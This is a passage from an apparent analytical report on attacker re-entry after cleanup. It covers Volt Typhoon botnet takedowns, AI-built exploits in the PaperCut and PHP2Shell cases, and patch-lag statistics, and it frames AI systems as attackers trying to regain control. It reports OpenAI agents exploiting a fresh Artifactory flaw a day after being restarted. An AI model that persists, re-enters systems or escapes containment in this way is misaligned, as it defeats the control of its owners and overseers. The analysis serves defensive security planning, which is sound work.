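| January 8 | Lumen blocks the backup server and another delivery server |

Lumen infers that the FBI began its removals between December 6 and 8, so the operators reacted within about two days. Over the four days from December 8, they contacted 3,045 devices, including 2,158 NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of the 6,613 online worldwide. Before that, they had exploited just over 100 devices in an average month, so they evidently could have worked much faster all along but hadn't needed to.

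The totals are approximate. Lumen's timeline lists about 3,246 addresses for December 9 alone, more than its total for all four days. The backup server and the first attack on the NetGear firewalls came before the warrant, so the operators had begun to expand or prepare for trouble before the FBI acted.

Lumen also calculated a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%, the share of devices (630 of the 3,045) that had contact with the operators' delivery server on more than one day in December. The operators may have captured, lost and recaptured some of the 630, while on others a first attempt may have failed. A device that they retook on the first try and then kept would appear on only one day, so it wouldn't be among the 630. And since the FBI cleaned only hundreds of routers, it had probably never touched most of the 3,045. The rate therefore can't be used as the probability that the operators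 win back a cleaned device, which nobody outside the operation seems to know.

Lumen blocked the control servers by *null-routing* them, meaning its network discarded all traffic to and from their addresses. It saw no new control servers during the rest of January and judged the KV cluster to be inert. The old routers were still online and still had their flaws, and the operators had just shown that they could reach thousands of them in a few days. But the operators no longer had working servers to control the routers from.

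The blocking was probably not the only cause. By Lumen's timeline, the last contact with the backup server came five days before Lumen blocked it. Lumen had also published its findings in mid-December, and a spying operation has good reason to abandon a network that is being watched. Volt Typhoon could do without the network, but an AI with nowhere else to run might have kept trying.

The JDY cluster, by contrast, grew back. It fell silent for about 15 days in December 2023, probably because its operators were busy trying to save the KV cluster. By mid-January 2024 it had shrunk from around 1,500 devices to 650, and Lumen blocked its new servers too. But by June 2026 Black Lotus Labs counted more than 1,500 devices again. The old cluster had consisted entirely of two Cisco router models, while the new one included equipment from at least seven manufacturers. Its operators now managed it through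 Tor, a network that hides where a server is and so presumably makes it harder to block.

So JDY returned to its earlier size, though not necessarily with the same devices. It is a less direct test than the KV cluster, because the FBI seems to have concentrated on KV and left JDY's devices alone. Lumen's figures don't show how quickly JDY recovered within those two and a half years.

Reports of an earlier comeback, in 2024, are less reliable. SecurityScorecard's *Botnet is back* describes new control servers early that year and an active cluster called JDYFJ in September. It also claims that Volt Typhoon had compromised 30% of the visible Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers in 37 days. SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet’s restoration underway* then presented this figure as part of a rebuilding effort since September. But the 37 days come from an earlier report, SecurityScorecard's *Volt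 Typhoon* (2024), and ran from December 1, 2023 to January 7, 2024, starting before the FBI's operation. The earlier report also said only that the routers "may have been compromised", because they had been in contact with known Volt Typhoon servers.

Even without that figure, the evidence points to some activity in September 2024. The name JDYFJ and the Cisco routers suggest that this was the surviving JDY cluster, although SecurityWeek reported that the network also included NetGear devices, which had made up most of the KV operators' targets. Black Lotus Labs still described the KV cluster as largely defunct in 2026. SecurityScorecard also reported that the routers contained web shells, which are small programs that give an attacker lasting remote control. If that report is right, the operators no longer relied only on breaking back in.

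### What the successful returns had in common

All five groups kept servers that the usual losses didn't affect. For Duqu 2.0 these were servers that rarely restarted, and for the others they were control servers that the victims didn't run. Defenders stopped the operations by reaching the control servers, by closing the flaws or, at Kaspersky in 2015, by finding the intruders throughout the network. None of the operations ended because too many devices had restarted.

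Volt Typhoon and NSO also had exploits that worked reliably, but NSO had to do much more work to keep a supply of them. The two Cisco flaws that SecurityScorecard suspected Volt Typhoon of using had been public since 2019. The routers will never get another update, so the operators could use the same exploits for as long as owners kept the devices plugged in. NSO needed a staff of developers to keep writing new exploits as Apple patched the flaws that the old ones used.

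The botnets fit the weak form of the claim well because their operators could use almost any router, and most owners neither maintained the devices nor noticed the intrusion. The phones are better evidence for the strong form, since the operators wanted particular people and some of the phones were fully updated, including an iPhone 12 on which Amnesty found a successful Pegasus attack in July 2021. But most of these victims didn't know they were targets, and a restart is much easier to overcome than an investigation. Once Kaspersky's researchers knew they were targets, they let the attackers return and captured the exploits.

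These cases can't show how often re-entry fails. Researchers write about operations that lasted long enough for someone to notice them, and an attacker that lost a device and never got back in may have left nothing to find. Many professional groups still install implants, which suggests that they don't expect to get back in easily everywhere.

Faster exploit development would have helped some of the five more than others. The KV operators already had exploits for thousands of routers and lost the cluster anyway. More exploits might have let them target a wider range of devices, as JDY's operators have since done, but wouldn't have restored their servers. The phone campaigns needed new exploits every time Apple blocked the old ones. An AI that could produce those in days would remove one of the main limits on returning to a well-maintained target, at least while the target's owner suspected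 nothing.

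## How fast a new way in can be made

The gap time is a single number in the models above, but it covers four steps. An attacker that has lost a machine has to find a flaw in something the machine runs, build a working exploit for it, reach the machine, and regain enough privileges to carry on as before. AI has made building exploits much faster, and reaching an exposed machine was already quick. The time needed to find a flaw is the hardest to judge, because most of the public evidence comes from attackers who had a hint about where to look.

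The attacker can prepare a spare exploit while it still controls the machine. If the owner then removes the attacker, it only has to reach the machine again and regain its privileges. With an n-day, someone else has already found the vulnerability.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

In 2017, RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and found that the median time to build one was 22 days. That count began once the exploit developers knew of the flaw, so it excludes the time spent finding it.

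In April 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. The model turned them into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a layer that confines malicious code, so these exploits alone would not have taken over anyone's computer. Anthropic also described two exploits that Mythos Preview built for known flaws in Linux. Each took less than a day and cost less than $2,000 at the company's public prices.

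An exploit's cost per break-in depends on how many machines it works on. A $2,000 exploit used on 440 servers, the number compromised in a campaign described below, would cost less than $5 per server. An attacker that wants one particular system pays the full amount each time it needs a new exploit to get back in.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a broader measure, which is how long a human would need for the attacks that a model can complete. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reports that this had reached about three hours by May 2026, compared with 30 minutes for Opus 4.6 at its release. The institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), and models with a larger allowance completed longer attacks. These figures rank attacks by difficulty, so they can't be used as gap times, but they suggest that an attacker with more computing power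 can manage harder break-ins with the same model.

Criminals have used AI to find flaws as well as to build exploits. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that the company believes AI developed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool, and that Google had high confidence that AI had helped to discover the flaw. The group planned a large-scale attack, but errors in its implementation probably interfered, and Google's warning to the tool's maker led to a fix. The exploit presumably also requires a valid password, so on its own it would be a poor tool for re-entry.

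### Reaching the machine and regaining privileges

An attacker can reach a machine on the open internet within minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that attackers discover systems with potential security problems within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit them within three minutes. An attacker returning to a machine it previously controlled can skip discovery because it knows the address. If the owner has since moved the machine behind a firewall, the attacker must first get through the firewall, and these timings no longer apply.

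An exploit often gives control of only one program with limited rights, which may be far less access than the attacker had before. AI agents can work quickly from there in favorable conditions. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that entered an Amazon decoy, a fake server set up to attract attackers. The agent picked out the tool that returned cloud credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions of the server's tools. It tested those credentials within ten seconds and then carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. But Amazon had put the credentials there for an intruder to find, so this is close to a best case for the attacker.

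The agent was as fast as any attacker on record at this stage, but it still used some of its 94 actions to set up scheduled jobs to preserve its access.

### PaperCut: four hours from an empty workspace to the first victim

PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published an advisory on August 27, 2026, about flaws that let an outsider run code on its customers' servers. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian set AI agents to work on the flaws. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise, a security company that records attacks with its sensors, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

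| Time since the workspace was created | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the fixed and unfixed software |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 1 hour 25 minutes | A scanning tool lists 462 possible targets |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | The attacker builds a private test network |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in at a real organization, in Australia |
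| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of that organization's Windows network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | The mass campaign begins, with 11 organizations breached in 26 seconds |
| 32 hours 30 minutes | More than 223 servers breached |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker breached at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. About 200 of the victims were in education, probably because schools and universities buy a lot of PaperCut software. The agents also hit a few organizations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

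After the initial break-in, the attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 victims and deeper system or network secrets from 147. It became domain administrator at only 12 organizations, which gave it control over every account and computer in their Windows networks. Gaining that control took between 5 and 144 minutes.

The networks outside the 12 weren't necessarily safe, because the attacker left many victims alone for days and GreyNoise stopped observing before the attacker had tried everywhere. But the outcome also depended on how well the victims had set up their networks. Some of the 12 had never fixed two Windows flaws from 2021. Others ran PaperCut on the server that manages the domain, or under an account with full rights over the domain. A cleanup that corrects such mistakes would make the next break-in less useful to the attacker, even if it succeeded.

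Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* adds the attacker's own record of what went wrong. Blackpoint, another security company, traced an attack on a PaperCut server to a machine where the operator had left the project files open to anyone. On September 1 the agents fed 517 targets into one run. A file from the same day sorts 291 failures by cause:

| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack ran but produced no sign of success | 161 |
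| The attacker could run commands but could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server rejected a change that the attack needed | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

The agents then broke down the 60 cases again, because a refused permission and a server that doesn't run Windows need different fixes. They fixed their tools and retried the failures, and could repeat this for up to 100 rounds. The software worked like the attacker in the earlier model, which can keep trying and loses only time when an attempt fails. But in at least one case, a filtering service from the internet company Cloudflare still blocked the attack.

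Blackpoint found no novel exploit technique in the files. It thought AI helped most by reducing the human work of researching, debugging and keeping track of hundreds of targets. A person still directed the project. After 80 minutes, the software prompted the user for permission to continue, and the user interrupted at least one long scan.

The PaperCut case is strong evidence that a moderately equipped attacker can build an exploit within hours. It doesn't test re-entry, because nobody had cleaned these servers before the attack. The attacker evidently didn't want to rely on the same exploit to get back in, since it added an administrator account and installed a tunneling program on some of the servers for lasting access. It would have known that an exploit built in an afternoon stops working on each server once its owner updates it.

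### Patches and rumors as starting points

The four hours don't include the four days between PaperCut's advisory and when the attacker created the workspace. Owners who installed the update during those four days escaped the attack. An attacker who used software to monitor for new patches could eliminate most of that delay.

Google's researchers found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left exposed, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*. The tool monitored popular web applications for security updates, worked out from each update what the maker had fixed, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it, with no human involved at any step. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, confirms that attackers used it in real attacks.

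A patch is a good starting point for writing an exploit because it proves that a flaw exists and shows roughly where. An AI can then search a few changed lines instead of a whole program. It can also check its work, since a correct exploit should succeed against the old version and fail against the new one.

Even a rough idea of a flaw can be enough to find an exploit. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described an experiment with a security flaw that was not yet public. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the result: Madhavapeddy's own AI agents found the exploit from a rough idea of the problem, and could have done so well before the patch came out. The developer Simon Willison commented that this seems incompatible with open-source projects' practice of keeping new flaws secret until a fix is ready. This is one person's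 account, and a stranger with the same hint might need longer, because a maintainer knows the code and can probably judge which leads are promising.

For re-entry, a rumor of a flaw is more useful than a patch, because it can come before owners have anything to install. An exploit made from a patch doesn't work against an owner who updates at once. Neither a rumor nor a patch helps much if it concerns the flaw the attacker used last time, since the attacker already knows about it. Once the owner fixes that flaw, the attacker has to wait for news of another or search without any.

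### PHP: attacks before the patch

In October 2026, news of a flaw in PHP became public before its fix. PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and it is far more widespread than OCaml. Two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP project published them with a fix on October 21.

Moses reports on the AWS Security Blog that someone using a commercial anonymization network tried to exploit PHP2Shell on one of Amazon's decoys on October 17, four days earlier. At that point, only people in on the secret should have known about the flaws. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the flaws leaked before the patch was released, and a request resembling an exploit reached the company's decoys about 16 hours before the release. Many attackers joined in once the flaws were public.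 Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 of these attempts from 414 addresses by October 28, but only two break-ins to GreyNoise's own vulnerable sensors. Both came from the same address on October 28, almost a week after the patch. So few break-ins suggest that most of the senders had an unreliable exploit or none at all. The ratio isn't a success rate for real servers, though, since presumably only some of the sensors run software that an exploit could take over.

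Some attackers had more success. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. These numbers are small for a flaw in such common software, which fits the SC Media UK headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

So the time to exploit for PHP2Shell depends on what counts as exploitation. It is minus four days if measured to Amazon's first recorded attempt, and plus seven if measured to the first success on a GreyNoise sensor. An attacker hoping to re-enter a server needs to succeed, and records of incoming requests alone don't show whether the attacker had a working exploit. OffSeq's decoys, for example, were built so that nobody could break into them. The same caution applies to Amazon's report that attackers tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software,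 within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

### Minus seven days and 80 days

Two well-known statistics on exploitation speed seem to contradict each other. Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the patch, compared with one day before it in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). The security firm VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation in the first half of 2026. Both trends point to faster exploitation, but the figures are almost three months apart.

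| | Mandiant, 2025 | VulnCheck, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Release of the patch | Publication in the CVE list, the public register of flaws |
| End of the clock | First known attack | Earliest evidence of exploitation |
| Statistic | Mean | Median |
| Result | −7 days | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |

Zero-days pull Mandiant's mean down because each one counts as a negative number, so a few early attacks can outweigh many later ones. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws five days after the patch and three flaws 35 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although owners had five days to patch seven of the ten flaws. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

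VulnCheck's median gives a flaw exploited a month before publication no more weight than one exploited the day before. It also covers many flaws for which evidence of attacks emerged only after months or years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* breaks the numbers down. Of nearly 500 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, 23% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days, or roughly 40%. A median of 80 days is what one would expect from that mixture of very early and very late attacks. (CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) calls the 80 days an average, which would be a different statistic.)

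The two results are compatible. A sizable minority of exploited flaws come under attack before anyone can patch them, while many others stay unused for months. That delay offers some relief to an owner choosing what to patch first. An AI looking for a way back in would care more about the flaws that are attacked early, and it could exploit the others sooner than human attackers have.

Neither statistic measures how long an exploit takes to build. The PaperCut attacker would be recorded as taking four days, although the work took only four hours of that. A flaw that attackers ignore for 79 days and then exploit in an afternoon would be recorded as taking 80 days. These numbers mostly depend on when attackers hear about a flaw, whether they find it worth using and when someone notices the exploitation.

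VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in the period. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, takes this as a sign that AI currently helps defenders more than attackers. The low rate eases the fear that publishing large numbers of AI-found flaws would set off a wave of attacks. But it is a poor guide to what an AI attacker could do, because an attacker that finds a flaw with AI has no reason to register it, so its finds would rarely appear among the 1,061. The PaperCut flaws wouldn't count either if AI had no part in finding them, even though AI built the exploits.

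The figure is also early. According to CyberScoop, the major AI programs for finding flaws started only in April and May 2026, so many of their finds had been public for less than the 80 days that exploitation typically takes. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from the group's own statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mandiant's Kutscher had been more cautious about the previous year, and did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

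### Finding a flaw in one particular machine

An attacker who will settle for any server can wait for the next flaw to become public and use it on servers that haven't been patched. PaperCut, exploit_agent and most of the PHP attacks fit this pattern. Other people find the flaw, AI builds the exploit, and the attacker targets whoever runs the affected software. This is enough for the weak form of the claim, as long as new flaws keep appearing and AI builds exploits faster than owners patch.

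The strong form requires the attacker to find a flaw on demand in one particular machine, whose owner has just closed the last hole and installed every update. There is less evidence on this case, and it is weaker.

The closest example is the Artifactory incident at OpenAI, where agents exploited a second previously unknown flaw in the same product a day after the company restarted them. If they found the flaw after the cleanup, the search took about a day. But they or earlier agents may have come across it in June, in which case the one-day gap shows only how quickly they used it. The agents had also spent weeks around this software, an advantage that an attacker returning to a familiar target would share.

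Human attackers provide a slower benchmark. Help Net Security describes how a group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months. That is fast enough to return to a well-maintained system a few times a year. The three-month gap doesn't show how long the group searched, or whether it already had the second exploit when it used the first.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being unusually secure. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. So an AI can find some flaw in a chosen, hardened program at a price that many attackers could afford. But the best-known of these flaws lets an outsider crash the machine, whereas an attacker that wants to get back in needs to control it.

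A real target usually runs many programs, and the attacker needs a usable flaw in only one that it can reach. This makes finding a flaw on demand easier than tests on a single product suggest. But the attacker can't switch to another target if the search fails, and it may not know which versions the owner installed after the cleanup. Nobody has published a success rate for AI systems trying to re-enter a fully patched machine chosen in advance.

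The benefit of building faster therefore depends on how long the attacker must first search for a flaw. In the earlier example with 17-day holds, shrinking the gap from 22 days to four hours raises the attacker's share of control from 44% to 99%, but only if it already knows a flaw. If it must first search for 30 days, the same cut in building time raises its share only from 25% to 36%. Also starting the search on the day it breaks in would help more. The attacker would then be without the machine for about 13 days per cycle and hold it 56% of the time, provided the owner's cleanup doesn't also close the new hole.

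## How fast fixes reach the machines

An attacker that relies on n-days needs owners who are slow to update. *Patch lag* is the time from the release of a fix to its installation on a given machine. It can be a few hours on a well-run server, but an abandoned router never gets the fix.

### From a reported flaw to a repaired machine

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show most of the steps. Researchers at several companies found them, partly with AI. To write a patch, the PHP project's maintainers had to understand the flaws and change the code without breaking the many programs that depend on it.

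The PHP project released its fix for four versions of the language on October 21. Many servers instead get PHP from the maker of their operating system, which has to adapt the fix and release it again. Devices with PHP built in need another release from the device maker. The security writer Sanabria points out that these include 12-year-old D-Link routers, Cisco appliances and network storage.

Then the owner has to decide whether to test the fix before installing it. A company may run its own programs that nobody has tried with the new version, and many companies allow changes only at set hours and after approval.

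Installing a fix is quick if the owner knows which machines need it. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) quotes Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify, who called the PHP update an afternoon's work for such an owner. But many organizations learn they have a forgotten PHP server only when an attacker finds it.

The last step is checking that the fix is in place, and the version number alone may not show this. The fixed release in the 8.3 series is 8.3.36, but *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) notes that a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports 8.3.6, because Ubuntu adds repairs to its older version. A server can also look patched when it isn't, because the old code may keep running if the owner installs the new version without restarting the web server.

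### What the 43 days measure

The most widely quoted figures on patching delays come from the telecom company Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. They cover flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which quotes the report, more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

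The security company Qualys supplied some of Verizon's data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more figures from Qualys's records. Each finding in those records is one flaw on one machine.

| Measure, for flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that organizations fixed completely (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
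| Median time from detecting a finding to closing it (Qualys) | 9 days | 9 days |
| Findings still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |
| Findings closed before CISA listed the flaw (Qualys) | 16.6% | 12.1% |

The 43 days and the 9 days seem to measure different things. A flaw presumably counts as fully fixed only when the organization has repaired its last affected machine, so one late repair can add weeks. The same effect helps explain the 26%. According to Qualys, owners have no near-term prospect of closing 9% of findings. If these were spread at random, an organization with 14 affected machines would repair 91% of them on average but all of them only 27% of the time, and an intruder needs only one unrepaired machine to get in.

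Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the 13,000 organizations as "polled", but Qualys describes anonymized records of repairs, so the figures apparently come from scans rather than a survey. They therefore cover organizations that scan their machines for flaws, and probably leave out home users, small firms without scanners, and most of the old routers that Volt Typhoon used. The flaws are also the ones that owners have the most reason to fix. Patching is probably slower for machines and flaws in general.

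None of these measures is exactly patch lag, because they start when a scanner detects the flaw or when CISA lists it. EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026) reports that CISA listed the PHP flaws on October 26. Counting from that date leaves out the first five days after the fix, which are the most useful to a fast attacker.

The decline from 2024 to 2025 came even though defenders did more work. By Qualys's count, findings rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million, and owners closed a record number of them. Verizon suggests that the data may show a limit to how fast any process can go when people sort, schedule and approve each fix. CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that even strong programs leave 60% to 70% of findings open after a week. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells products for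 this, but judging by these numbers, hiring a few more people probably wouldn't be enough.

This limit applies to the whole workload. An organization that drops everything else can still fix one flaw in an afternoon.

### Systems that update themselves and systems that never will

The lag depends heavily on who has to install the fix.

| System | Who installs the fix | What usually delays it |
|---|---|---|
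| Web browser | The browser itself | Users who don't restart it |
| Cloud service | The provider, for all customers | The provider's own testing and gradual rollout |
| Company server | The company's staff | Testing, approval and the queue of other fixes |
| Network appliance | The company's staff, once the maker has released a fix | The maker's schedule, and the loss of connection during the update |
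| Industrial equipment | The operator, often together with the maker | Waiting for a planned shutdown |
| Unsupported device | Nobody | There is no fix |

Browsers and cloud services are poor targets for an attacker that relies on n-days, because one company's decision can update a huge number of machines. Industrial equipment is the slowest to be updated of the systems that are still supported. Stopping a production line for an update costs money, and a fault afterwards could injure someone, so an operator may reasonably wait months. Many of these machines have no direct connection to the internet, which protects them unless the attacker is already inside the network.

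Patching also varies among company systems. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) finds that in nearly all product categories, more than half of the affected machines lacked the fix. The worst were development tools, followed by hypervisors, which run many virtual machines on one computer, and software for managing computers remotely. The last two are particularly useful to an attacker because each can give control of many other machines. They resemble the well-connected machines in the epidemic model, which keep an outbreak going after most others are clean.

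Some systems will never get a fix. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or anything older, and Jardim estimates that roughly half of all PHP websites run these versions. Some sites may still get fixes from the maker of their operating system. But sites that nobody has updated in years usually have nobody watching them either, as Jardim notes, so an attacker would get an open flaw and a long hold time.

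### The race in numbers

Suppose owners fix half of the remaining open machines every *h* days. The share still open *t* days after the release of the fix is then

2^(−t/h)

| Attack begins | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours after the fix | almost 100% open | 96% open |
| 1 day after | 98% | 79% |
| 4 days after | 91% | 40% |
| 28 days after | 52% | less than 1% |

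The PaperCut attacker started four days after the advisory. Of 10,000 vulnerable servers, an attacker starting then would find about 9,100 still open if owners patched slowly and about 4,000 if they patched ten times faster, so the faster patching removes only a little more than half of the targets. An attacker that needs 1,000 servers could start as late as about 100 days after the advisory if patching is slow, or about 10 days if it is fast.

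An AI that builds exploits within hours gains most against owners who patch in days, a pace that used to protect them fairly well. In the table, cutting the attacker's delay from four days to four hours more than doubles the number of targets among these owners. It barely helps against slow owners, because nearly all of their machines are still open after four days.

Owners don't patch at a constant rate. Qualys saw 35% of findings still open after 28 days, and the last 9% mostly stays open. At a constant rate, half of the remaining findings would be fixed every 18 or 19 days, so only 9% would be left after about 64 days, and those would keep disappearing at the same rate. A fast attacker can use vulnerabilities before most owners have patched them, and a patient one can use those that stay open.

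New flaws also keep appearing. Suppose a fix comes out every 30 days on average for a flaw that would let an outsider take over a given machine, and the attacker has an exploit immediately. If half of the machines still missing a fix get it every 30 days, the average lag is 43 days (the match with Verizon's median is a coincidence). A machine then has 43/30, or about 1.4, unpatched flaws on average. If the flaws arrive at random and owners patch each one independently, 76% of machines have at least one unpatched flaw at any moment. For the faster owners, the figure is 13%.

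If an attacker doesn't care which machines it breaks into, even 13% left unpatched is plenty. Once the owners of those machines install the fix, the next fix exposes another group that hasn't installed it yet. In practice, the same neglected machines would be vulnerable repeatedly, which makes the attacker's search easier.

Averages are much less informative about a particular target. If a cleanup has left it fully up to date, an attacker with only n-days has to wait for the next usable flaw, which takes 30 days on average in this example. In the earlier population model, a wait that long reduced the attacker's share to 20%. The attacker then has to break in before the owner installs the fix, and an owner who has just dealt with a break-in may install it within hours. The PaperCut agents needed almost four hours, so an owner who patched within three would have been safe from them even if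 the agents had started at the moment of release.

### Three days for the worst flaws

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on June 10, sets deadlines for US civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws. It gives attackers' use of AI as one reason, since this may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. How urgent a fix is depends on four factors: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether exploiting it gives partial or total control.

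Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria. They must also check whether somebody has already broken in, because, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* puts it, "a fix rarely evicts an intruder". Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for the US government, makes its matching rules mandatory by the same date.

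CISA expects agencies to find the time by postponing less urgent work. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Flaws that look harmless today therefore stay open longer. An AI might be able to exploit some of them by combining several minor flaws or automating an attack that people considered too laborious.

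Accounts differ on when the three-day deadline applies. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that three of the criteria are enough. The difference would have mattered for the PHP flaws, which on a public web server probably met three criteria as soon as the fix came out but didn't meet the fourth until CISA listed them five days later.

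Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch this fast today, and expects three-day deadlines to come up often. The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Butera had already answered such doubts, saying CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could meet the longer deadline.

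Patching within three days would have been fast enough against the PaperCut campaign, but it would be too slow against a tool like exploit_agent if it can turn a new patch into a working attack within hours.

The usual objection to shorter deadlines is that hasty patches break things. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. That update wasn't a patch for a vulnerability, but it reached customers quickly and automatically, as a fast patch would. An owner can reduce the risk by updating a few machines first and waiting a few hours or a day before updating the rest. Most owners can accept that delay if attacks take a week to arrive. If attacks arrive the same afternoon, the owner has to choose between a possible outage and a possible break-in.

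### Patches written by AI

AI can also help write the patch. This mainly shortens the time between the report of a flaw and the release of a fix, when the maker knows about the flaw but customers can't do anything about it. Every day saved is valuable if the flaw has leaked, as in the PHP case. But patch lag starts only when the fix is released, so better tools for writing patches don't by themselves reduce Verizon's 43-day figure.

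They might even lengthen them. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) advises security teams to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds flaws faster. If makers use AI to write fixes at the same pace, owners will have more of them to test and install, and each new patch also gives attackers a hint about the flaw it fixes. A patch can also stop the one exploit that came with the bug report but leave the underlying mistake in place. Someone therefore still has to review each patch, and the time this takes may become the new bottleneck.

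AI would shorten patch lag if owners let it find the affected machines, test the fix against the company's own programs, install it and undo it if something fails. Abbasi proposes roughly this kind of automation. Owners would have to let the software change important systems without asking, which would make its mistakes more damaging and the software an attractive target for attackers.

### Filters and shutdowns

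Owners can also block an attack before they have the patch. A web application firewall sits in front of a website and discards requests that resemble a known attack. Cloudflare runs one for its customers and can add a rule for all of them at once, so owners don't have to install anything. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that Cloudflare's rules against the PHP attacks took effect at 3:02 a.m. UTC on October 21, and the patches came that afternoon.

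A filter protects only traffic that passes through it, and an attacker may find a form of the attack that it doesn't recognize. Cloudflare says its rules for two WordPress flaws reduce the risk during an update but don't fix the vulnerable code. Filters can also block legitimate visitors. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that in November 2026, Cloudflare set six new rules against another flaw, Java4Shell, to log suspicious requests by default rather than block them, because of the risk of false alarms. The pressure to act within hours thus creates the same problem for filters as for patches.

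The most drastic measure is to take the service offline. On October 21, the Dutch cybersecurity agency and Oxford City Council took their websites down, and Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reports that Finland suspended public online government services. EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026) names the operator of a Finnish job site, Valtiolle.fi, and adds the European Patent Office. Banks, airlines and railways also shut down online services while they patched, according to Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026).

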